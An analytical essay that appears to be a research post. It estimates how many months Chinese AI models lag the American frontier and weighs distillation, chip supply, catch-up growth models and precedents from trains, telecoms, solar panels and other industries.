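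Developers can train their models on public tests or similar questions. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI based its eight-month estimate on tests it chose in advance, some of them private. V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on a popular public test of fixing software, and 16 points behind on CAISI's private programming test. Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

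That is reasonable evidence that Chinese developers tune their models to public tests more than American developers do, and Epoch AI suspects the same of open models in general. The evidence is not conclusive, because the private test may be harder, which would spread the scores out. Nobody outside CAISI can check the test, and CAISI is part of a government that is trying to slow China down.

A company's choice of tests can make its model look better than it is, even if the model wasn't trained on the answers. Scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 results Moonshot published for Kimi K3 measured work with images or long tasks using software tools, and that none measured hacking, biology or the handling of very long documents.

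Finally, leaderboards leave out models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and in April the company gave access only to selected organisations. Scaling01 estimates the model's ability at 161 points on Epoch AI's index, above any Chinese model then or three months later. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, comparisons of public models make the lag look shorter than it is. Scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in America could add about a month.

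### Is the lag shrinking?

The lag is clearly shorter than in early 2024, when China had nothing as good as a year-old American model. The trend since 2025 is much less certain. The UK institute's figures for hacking fell by two or three months between 2025 and mid-2026, and CAISI's overall estimate fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. But Epoch AI found that open models were slightly further behind closed ones in early 2026 than they had been from 2023 to October 2025, four months rather than three. (The earlier figure covers a period when some of the best open models were American.)

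The two main indexes also show different trends. On Artificial Analysis' index, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones since about August 2025, and scaling01's trend lines show them overtaking American models in late 2027. On Epoch AI's index, the trend lines never cross. Scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's index because it accounts for how hard each test is, whereas in July more than half of the Artificial Analysis score came from short coding problems and tasks using software tools. Epoch AI's index seems the better choice for dating when China reaches a given level of general ability, though the Artificial Analysis index may be more useful for judging which models businesses will buy.

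Most estimates for 2026 are biased low because they date from the release of a new Chinese model, when the lag is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until another Chinese model surpasses that one. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on 16 July 2026. If no Chinese model surpassed it before early December, the lag had grown to nine or ten months by then. GLM-5.4 may have done so, but an average over every day, such as Epoch AI's seven months, is still more reliable than a figure from launch week.

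The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K3's preliminary score has a 90 per cent confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2. The American frontier passed the bottom of that range in December 2025 and the top in late April 2026, so K3's lag at release could have been anything from under three months to about seven. A two-month change from one estimate to the next is well within this uncertainty.

Chinese models probably trailed the American frontier by about a year in early 2024. The lag then probably fell to six or seven months and has shown no firm trend, though it may have dipped in July 2026 and grown somewhat since. It would be rash to be more precise than this.

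If the frontier speeds up, the gap in ability can grow even while the lag in time stays the same. Scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's public models have been gaining 18 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. Chinese models can therefore need more time to reach America's present level than has passed since American models reached China's. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

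### The dispute over distillation

A steady lag could come from copying or from independent work. In AI the argument has centred on distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model thousands of difficult questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Distillation in a stricter sense requires access to the stronger model's internal calculations, which American companies do not sell.

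AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. The researchers warned that relying too much on this method could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

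Distillation is common in many countries and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

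Some evidence supports the American view. Chinese companies have kept pace with far less computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two of its Chinese rivals combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. One of the people who described GLM-5.5's delay to Reuters blamed it partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If losing access to American models' answers delayed GLM-5.5, those answers must have been useful to its developer. But this explanation comes from one unnamed person and covers only one model.

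Other facts fit less well. GPT-5.6 Sol came out only a week before Kimi K3, and Fable 5 five weeks before, so Moonshot can hardly have learned much from either, though it could have used their predecessors. In *America First*, mtslive is confident that K3 borrowed something from American models but points out that Chinese labs also invented techniques that American labs have since adopted.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so weak at hacking. This is plausible because American models refuse many requests for help with attacks, which leaves less to copy. But GLM-5.2 was closer to the American frontier in hacking than overall, so not every Chinese model is especially weak at hacking.

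The cleanest test of distillation's effect would be to train the same model twice, once with outputs from American models and once without, and compare the results. A Chinese company could do this but has little reason to publish what it finds. American companies could help by disclosing how many answers each Chinese developer collected from their models, on which subjects and when. If distillation matters most, Chinese models should improve soonest on the subjects where their developers collected the most answers.

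Distillation is only one of the ways China learns from the United States. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the abilities of Chinese models into homegrown ones, which come from domestic computing power, talent and data, and those derived from America. Besides distillation, the sources of derived abilities include smuggled chips, purchased training exercises, espionage, researchers returning from America, and the use of American models to speed up research. Published papers and the example of a successful product would also count. In the catch-up model, distillation therefore contributes only part of the diffusion rate φ, and stopping it would not reduce φ to zero.

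The new restrictions may provide a rough test in 2027 of whether distillation is the main reason for China's progress. If it is, the lag should grow as American safeguards improve. But the lag could also grow because the United States began restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres on 19 November 2026. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to increase from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. Comparing Moonshot's progress with that of developers that train entirely inside China could help to separate the two effects, because those developers would lose answers from American models but no foreign computing power.

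## Whether AI resembles the earlier industries

The comparison with China's earlier industries works only if AI resembles them in the respects that let China catch up. But China's position differs across parts of AI. Its AI chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, its models are months behind, and some of its applications may be ahead. For example, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the technology executive Graylin ranks video generators from the Chinese companies Kuaishou and ByteDance above OpenAI's and Google's.

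### Copying a product made of information

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it the same day. By contrast, Sifang still had to learn how to build the trains even though it had Kawasaki's drawings. Copying should therefore be faster in AI than in any factory industry, and so far it has been, with lags usually measured in months.

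However, China now produces most of the best model weights that anyone can download. Graylin points out that Cursor, an American programming software company, built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The leading American models are closed, so Chinese developers can collect the models' answers but cannot take the models apart the way Huawei once took apart foreign telephone exchanges.

American labs also keep many of their methods secret. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company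 had thought hard before publishing even one measure of its progress, because it would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

Public knowledge still helps a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or nearly doubled every year. A Chinese developer could have made these gains without distillation or spying. But the experiments were tiny compared with frontier training runs, and the largest labs also have private data.

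In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the weights.

### Whether methods or chips set the pace

AI also depends on advanced chips, and chipmaking is the industry in which China has been slowest to catch up. If chips determine progress in AI, then AI should be grouped with semiconductors rather than with the industries in which China has caught up.

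Anthropic published evidence in December 2026 that methods matter more than outsiders had thought. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that much of the recent improvement in AI had come from better algorithms and not only from more computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

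China has enough chips for training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has the capacity of roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100s, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, the data centre could complete such a run in about five weeks. In practice it might take much longer, since DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips.

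This worried the pseudonymous writer backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) because many proposals for controlling AI assume that dangerous models will need enormous, easily monitored data centres. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the best ones may have used more. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a follower that doesn't know Anthropic's methods would need more computing power to get the same result, so secrecy would make a shortage of chips worse.

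Chips matter more for research than these figures suggest, because researchers have to test many ideas before the final training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. In this model, a lab with equally good researchers and a tenth of Anthropic's computing, which is more than some Chinese rivals had in 2025, would progress at 0.1^0.45, or 35 per cent, of the speed. It would need more than six times as much research labour to make up the difference. The exponents are uncertain, but the equation describes original research, and a follower that copies a result avoids paying for the experiments that failed.

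Copied methods may also help a lab less if it has fewer chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more as training runs get larger. In the paper's invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the benefit grows smoothly between those points, a follower training with a tenth of the larger amount, 10²⁴ operations, would still gain about threefold, so the handicap is modest.

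So far, the lag has depended more on methods than on chips, as Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far less computing power. But they have mostly used Nvidia's chips, and others have paid for much of the exploration. A chip shortage should therefore reduce China's own-innovation rate, λ, more than its diffusion rate, φ.

### "From 1 to 10"

China usually won markets with mature products. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* argues that China became America's peer by selling good-enough products at very low prices, and that it may do the same in AI. But AI has no settled design, whereas solar companies had decades to make an established kind of cell cheaper.

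Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The loss is the average of −log p over text the model has not seen before, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

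In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. The main source of OpenAI's progress therefore changed twice in about four years.

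Chinese developers adopted the new method quickly, as DeepSeek did with R1. A follower that had spent those years perfecting the method of 2023 would have fallen far behind. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that about half of the recent progress in open-weight reasoning models did not depend on better pretraining. Changes of method may even help China, as new generations of mobile technology helped Huawei, if Chinese developers can learn how the new method works.

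Chinese scholars disagree about whether China could make such changes first. Huang Ping, whose essay Sinification translated, thinks China is weak at making original breakthroughs (going "from 0 to 1") and strong at improving and commercialising them (going "from 1 to 10"). Some Chinese experts are more optimistic and place the country at "8 to 10", advanced enough to build a technological system independent of America's. Zheng Yongnian puts it at about "4 to 7". Most of the research institutes and companies that Huang's team studied in two of China's richest regions also considered Chinese technology middling.

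Huang offers a cultural explanation, following the philosopher Wu Guosheng, who holds that Chinese tradition values useful learning over knowledge for its own sake. The economist Justin Yifu Lin instead blames the old civil service examinations for holding back potential innovators. Neither explanation accounts well for recent change, because the share of Chinese patents' newer scientific ideas that come from within China has risen far too quickly since 2000 for a difference in ancient traditions to explain.

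The two kinds of innovation are also hard to distinguish in AI. DeepSeek's V2 model used a new design to reduce running costs, which Huang would presumably count as going from 1 to 10. But o3 was also an improvement on an existing kind of model.

Huang recommends that China spend less on basic research, since foreigners cannot keep basic knowledge secret, and concentrate on keeping up in the most urgent technologies. He thinks "not losing" would be enough. This is a sensible plan for a follower with a high φ, but it relies on others to keep making breakthroughs and revealing how they work. That was a safe assumption for trains because China could license the technology, but it is less safe for AI now that American labs publish less.

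### Leading through adoption

China might also lead by using AI more widely, even with slightly worse models. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (China Leadership Monitor), Ding (2024) argues that adoption matters more for a general-purpose technology, which can transform many industries, than for an ordinary one. In Ding's account, the United States rose before 1914 mainly by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories, not by dominating new industries such as electricity and chemicals.

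But Ding thought China was bad at this kind of adoption. Mobile payments and high-speed rail were exceptions, and Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial software and smart sensors. Many businesses get AI through cloud computing, which American companies used at more than twice the Chinese rate in 2018. Ding also cited censorship, a shortage of people trained in AI, and weak links between universities and companies. Much of this evidence was already old in 2024.

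Graylin takes the opposite view, that China is spreading "good enough" AI while America pursues human-level AI. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users, and Alibaba's Qwen models have had over 700 million downloads. The government is also promoting adoption through its AI Plus plan of August 2025, which sets targets of 70 per cent AI penetration in six broad areas by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

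CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* collects surveys that point in different directions:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI, 2024 (SAS) | 83% | 65% |
| Organisations using AI, 2025 (McKinsey) | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Working-age people using AI, 2025 (Microsoft) | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

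Neither country clearly leads in adoption. China uses more robots, although it also has far more factory workers, and America is ahead in cloud computing. Downloads of Qwen are poor evidence about adoption in China because many of its users are foreign, including Airbnb, which uses it for customer service.

In solar panels and batteries, a large market share eventually helped Chinese firms improve their technology, because they learned by making more. The same may not happen with open-weight models. As Graylin notes, Chinese developers can't see in detail how people use models that run on other people's computers, so Alibaba learns much less from 700 million downloads than it would from 700 million conversations on its own service. Wide adoption can bring in money for research, but it doesn't by itself help anyone reach a new level of capability sooner.

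### Leads that compound

AI models increasingly help to develop their successors, which trains did not do. If this makes the leader improve faster and faster, China may not have the decade or two that it had to catch up in other industries.

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

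OpenAI's figures seem to show a sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

Mainly because of METR's study, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Even in trains, the fastest of the earlier cases, China took 11 years to go from its first copy to the lead. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a forecast based on the earlier industries could be correct that China will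 catch up in the 2030s and still be of little use, because the most important events would already have happened.

There are other explanations for the acceleration:

- Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have bought more computing for experiments as its researchers became more productive. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to under half.
- gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its sudden improvement may be two years of ordinary research arriving at once.
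- In a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.
- The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it.

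Progress at the AI frontier has very probably sped up. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of this in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. It is much less clear whether this acceleration will cause further acceleration, since one-off improvements would explain most of the data.

A faster frontier does not necessarily lengthen the lag. The table shows the three illustrative followers from the catch-up model if the frontier starts doubling every six months instead of every year, while λ and φ stay the same.

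| Follower | Lag before | Lag after | Frontier's performance relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure follower | 7 months | 6 months | Rises from 1.5 to 2 times |
| Mixed | 7 months | 7 months | Rises from 1.5 to 2.3 times |
| Largely independent | 7 months | 10 months | Rises from 1.5 to 3.3 times |

The pure follower keeps up best because a wider gap gives it more to copy. But all three fall further behind in performance. If the leader kept its newest methods and models secret, φ would fall and the lags would grow.

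Followers can also use AI in their own research, though a shortage of chips limits the benefit. In Tadepalli's equation, doubling research labour without adding computing power speeds up progress by 46 per cent, while doubling both speeds it up by 100 per cent. If a lead in AI compounds, whoever has more chips would therefore have the advantage.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that greater capabilities will transform society quickly. They think how fast people and organisations change will matter more than the capabilities themselves. If they are right, a lead of six months or a year would bring less economic or military power than many American strategists expect, and a follower would have more time to respond. But their argument is about the effects of AI, so it gives little reason to think the gap between American and Chinese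 models will stay small.

The leaders may also choose to slow down. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, and OpenAI supported the call for a slower pace without giving specifics, according to news reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

### The closest precedent for each layer

Several conditions help to explain why some earlier industries caught up faster than others. AI meets them unevenly:

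| Condition | Chips | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-moving frontier | No | No | No |
| Willing foreign sellers | Few, and governments restrict them | They sell answers but not weights or methods | Not needed |
| Buyers for an inferior product | Yes, since the export controls | Yes, at home and among users who want low prices | Yes |
| Change of technology that devalues old skills | No | Partly, with reasoning models | Too early to tell |
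| Freedom from chokepoints | No | No, because of chips | Mostly |

The closest precedent for AI chips is China's own record in advanced logic chips. If AI chips follow it, China will lag by several years and won't reach parity before the 2030s. Chinese chips do now have the buyers they used to lack. American Affairs reports that the city of Beijing refunds 40 per cent of the cost of computing on Chinese chips and 30 per cent on foreign ones. But Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand helps less than it did for solar panels or batteries.

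Internet platforms are the best precedent for AI applications. If applications follow the same path, Chinese companies will dominate at home, copy many American products quickly and invent some that Americans then copy. Chinese platforms took about 20 years to reach that last stage, but AI applications can start with the engineers, investors and users that the platforms developed. China is therefore likely to lead in particular kinds of application before 2030, and may already lead in video.

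AI models most resemble telecommunications equipment, which also advanced quickly, required expensive research and went through generations of technology that each gave followers another chance to catch up. Huawei's lag shrank with each generation and disappeared in 4G, and the lag of Chinese AI models has shrunk since early 2024. If they followed Huawei's pattern, one or two more changes of method would bring Chinese models roughly level with American ones, probably before 2030, and neither country would get far ahead after that.

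That forecast is probably too favourable to China. China's lag in AI models has shown no clear downward trend since 2025, and Huawei caught up in 4G a decade before it lost access to American technology. Telecommunications companies also agree on each new standard in shared committees, so Huawei could read its rivals' proposals long before those rivals had products to sell. AI companies have no such committees, and the leading labs are trying to keep their best methods from one another as well as from China.

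## What the precedents predict without safety-motivated labs at the frontier

The earlier industries show what China does when a foreign company is ahead. In AI, that company has usually been DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so any forecast for a world without them needs an assumption about who would have led instead. If nobody had founded the three labs and everything else had been the same in 2010, their researchers would have found other jobs, many at Google.

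The United States would probably still have led. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. In June 2020, a month after OpenAI described GPT-3, Google described a translation model with more than three times as many weights, though a translation model is a safer investment than a general-purpose one. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj compares the labs' founders with Leo Szilard, the physicist who kept quiet about the possibility of a nuclear bomb until he believed that Germany was building one. henryaj argues that it isn't obvious that anyone else was spending millions on AI.

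The counterfactual could take at least three forms:

- A late frontier: Google, Meta or another company gets the same results a few years later, then advances at the speed we have seen.
- A slow frontier: foreign companies start on time but advance at half the speed.
- No demonstration: nobody outside China shows that very large models work.

Without safety-motivated labs, it seems most likely that the same advances would have come later, because Google had the researchers, the chips and the money. It is also plausible that the frontier would have advanced more slowly, if rivalry between the labs drove much of the spending. It is unlikely that nobody would have shown what the technology could do, but considering that case isolates how much China needed an example to follow.

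### What a foreign leader supplies

Foreign companies gave Chinese followers much more than designs.

| Industry | Proof that it could be done | Designs | Machines and parts | Trained people | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed trains | Japan's 1964 line | Licences from four companies | Some parts | Training under the licences | None |
| Telecommunications equipment | Each new generation until 4G | Joint ventures and published standards | Chips | Engineers from joint ventures | Foreign phone companies |
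| Solar panels | Panels already on sale | Published cell designs | Complete production lines | Founders trained in Australia | Germany and Spain |
| Electric cars | Tesla | Battery chemistry from Texas | Some machinery | A science minister from Audi | Tesla, for batteries |
| Internet platforms | American companies | Visible products and free software | Phone operating systems | Founders and investors with American experience | Few before TikTok |
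| Advanced chips | Each new TSMC process | Licensed processes | Lithography machines, until the controls | Engineers from TSMC | Some chip designers |
| AI models, from the three labs | GPT-3 and ChatGPT | Early papers, later the models' answers | None | Few | None |

The labs helped mainly by proving what would work. GPT-3 showed that a language model could learn many new tasks simply by becoming much larger, and ChatGPT showed that the public wanted one. Most of the other help came from elsewhere. Nvidia made the chips, and Google and many universities published the basic methods. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University and reportedly made a point of hiring homegrown talent.

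Chinese developers also trained their models on answers from the labs' models, a practice called distillation. But Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee that several other factors were "at least as important" as distillation to China's ability to follow quickly.

Knowing that a technology is possible can greatly help a country catch up, even without access to the design. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, 15 years after the United States and less than three years after its own first atomic bomb. The American physicist Steve Hsu says that the Chinese physicist Yu Min worked out the American two-stage mechanism independently, because China had no spies who could obtain it. Much of the history is still secret, so Hsu may be wrong about how little China knew. If he is right, Chinese physicists needed no foreign design once they knew that such a bomb was possible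 and the state had made it a top priority.

### The growth model in each world

The catch-up model gives a delay for each of these scenarios. The three illustrative followers are each seven months behind a frontier that doubles every year. At that pace, each would improve 64-fold in six years, roughly the time since GPT-3. The table shows how much later they would reach that level if the foreign frontier paused for two years, advanced at half speed, or stopped permanently.

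| Follower | Late frontier (two-year pause) | Slow frontier (half speed) | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure follower (λ = 0) | 2.0 years | 5.5 years | Never reaches it |
| Mixed (λ = 0.25) | 2.0 years | 5.1 years | 10 years |
| Largely independent (λ = 0.5) | 1.8 years | 2.0 years | 2.2 years |

With a late frontier, the kind of follower hardly affects the delay, because the leader soon sets the pace again, but it does affect who leads in the meantime. The pure follower never leads, the mixed follower draws level after about a year and then leads for 19 months, and the largely independent one leads for nearly five years.

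If the frontier advances slowly, only the largely independent follower overtakes it. The other two can't advance faster than even this slower leader, so they lose more than five years.

With no demonstration, almost everything depends on λ. The mixed follower catches up with the stationary frontier in about a year, then needs another 15 to do alone what it would have done in six with a leader. For example, once it is ahead, its time to reach a given level is

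t = ln(64/1.5)/0.25 = 15 years

where 1.5 is the level at which the foreign frontier stopped and 64 is the target.

These figures are too favourable to China in one respect. They keep each follower's λ fixed, although much of China's present ability to innovate in AI comes from studying American work since 2020.

### How independent Chinese AI would be

The earlier industries give good evidence that λ is well above zero. Huawei stayed level with Ericsson after Ren Zhengfei said in 2016 that it had nobody left to follow. Chinese battery makers kept cutting their prices faster than North American makers did. Chinese engineers kept improving trains after they had learned all they could from the licensed technology, and ByteDance changed short video enough for American companies to copy it.

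None of these technologies improved as fast as AI has. The battery capacity a dollar could buy doubled only every three years or so in the 2010s, and trains improved far more slowly. But nobody abroad was improving batteries or trains much faster, so the slow pace isn't evidence that China was a weak follower. A more useful measure is how fast China could progress alone relative to the frontier.

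In the study of ideas in Chinese patents, nearly half of the newer scientific ideas that Chinese inventors used in 2025 originated in China. If AI matched that average and each idea contributed equally, λ would be roughly 46 per cent of the frontier's speed, or 0.32 in the example. AI is probably below the average, because Chinese AI patents still depend heavily on American frontier technology and Chinese labs have far fewer chips for experiments. On the other hand, American labs have adopted some Chinese techniques.

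The best guess for λ today therefore seems to be between a third and a half of the frontier's speed, which puts China closer to the mixed follower than to either extreme. The value was presumably lower in 2020.

### Paying for an unproven product

A high λ shows that Chinese engineers can improve a product that already works, but not that anyone in China would have funded the first very large language model.

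Hsu found Chinese science strong at building large experiments but weaker at developing new concepts, partly because universities decide promotions by counting papers and citations. He called the resulting networks of professors and former students "mafia-like", though he thought Western science was moving the same way. Chinese venture capitalists were also cautious and long preferred companies that resembled an American success.

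The sums invested were also much smaller than in America. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI had raised, including from its stock market listing, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. The comparison was made after ChatGPT's release, when it was widely known that such models could sell.

There are counterexamples. Chinese cities bought electric buses before anyone knew how to run thousands of them, and the government spent years on its own 3G standard. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later created DeepSeek, had acquired about 10,000 Nvidia chips before ChatGPT appeared. But electric buses and mobile networks already existed in other forms, and High-Flyer bought most of its chips after GPT-3.

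Even a government ready to take the risk might have chosen another approach. According to Transformer, Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AI institute in Beijing, doubts that making language models larger will lead to AGI. Zhu and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Without GPT-3, Chinese AI might have put more of its money into robotics. It could have led the world in that field but reached today's language models many years later than it did.

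### Would China have started the race?

In *The State of Chinese AI* (November 2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that Chinese developers were "chasing Western taillights because that's derisked and requires no leaps of faith". Gwern called this an extreme case, made to counter claims that China was about to overtake, and expected Chinese AI to remain "just 6 months behind" even if America dropped its sanctions.

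Gwern suggested three questions to check over the next 18 months. The first was where the research result that everyone was rushing to imitate would come from. Two months later, it came from DeepSeek, although R1 was itself a response to OpenAI's o1. The second was which country would have the best AI data centre after a year, and the third was whose models people would use for the hardest tasks after 18 months. The answer to both was the United States. The forecast of a six-month lag has also held up very well.

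That same month, Gwern made a stronger claim in a comment that Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* reprinted: "There is no race." In Gwern's view, China would let the Americans spend their money, then copy the results and sell them more cheaply, and so "be the BYD to the Tesla". Gwern based this largely on a podcast that Hsu had recorded in Shanghai after three weeks of meetings with Chinese scientists, investors and technologists.

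Hsu's own words differ from Gwern's account. He reported "quiet confidence" that China would complete the AI training it needed and would not "fall way behind in the race for AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability). He also said there were national plans to build the data centres and make the chips. When Larks (2024) posted Gwern's comment for discussion in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, a reader called it a "somewhat lossy reflection" of the podcast. Hsu later clarified that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier and would pursue "very obvious wins", including AI.

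Hsu's account is therefore weak evidence that China had no interest in competing, but better evidence for the narrower claim that China follows well. His contacts were confident about keeping up, and by 2024 American companies had made AI an obvious win. Hsu could not name most of these contacts or repeat much of what they said, so it is hard to know how far they spoke for the government.

Official documents give Gwern more support. In 2024, a congressional commission urged America to race for AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, searched the commission's 793-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending the race, and no evidence that China was racing. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set a target of one trillion yuan for the industry, which Lovely considers ordinary growth. Transformer adds that the AI Plus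 plan does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power.

Transformer also retells a New Yorker report that in 2017, three years before GPT-3, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete, and one official concluded that it was a sales pitch. If China really had started such a project by then, that would be strong evidence that it didn't need an American example.

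Critics reply that this kind of reading has a bad record. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI* collects confident predictions that China lacked the resources or the interest to compete, and complains that few of the people who made them have admitted their mistake. In the discussion below it, Lovely answers that DeepSeek's models were impressive but did not advance the frontier of capability, though he concedes that their success made the Communist Party more interested in AGI. The critic is right that many people underestimated how fast China could follow, but that speed does not show that China would be willing to go first.

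### Does dependence mean China would slow down too?

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if America slowed down, China would slow down too, because it would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. An article in Lawfare argued that if DeepSeek had distilled an OpenAI model, it was doubtful whether Chinese labs could build the best models from scratch.

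Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that smuggled chips and stolen technology keep China one to two years behind instead of four or five. The estimate rests mostly on private conversations, and the measured gap has been shorter than either figure. Anthropic likewise says that Chinese labs have "world-class talent" but have stayed close through large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells competing models and has called for tighter controls.

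This argument is sound for a pure follower, but Chinese labs' dependence on answers from American models today does not prove that they couldn't progress without them. A company that can buy good training data cheaply has little reason to make its own. tilmanr and Schaeffer are right that the useful question is how large the gap would be if America slowed, and nobody has measured that yet. mtslive proposes measuring the share of each foreign model's ability that comes from public American models, which would help.

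Others think China would continue regardless. CEPA expects Beijing to reach advanced AI "sooner or later, probably within a handful of years", and cites the success of DeepSeek and Moonshot as evidence of Chinese ability. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate that the Party was "mobilizing vast national resources to try to catch up and surpass us". In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) rejects much of the usual argument for racing but agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues.

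The forum commenter alesziegler bases the same view on China's record in the earlier industries, and argues that because China was behind in almost everything in 1990 and now leads in many fields, its leaders know they can catch up and have no reason to accept a permanently inferior position in AI.

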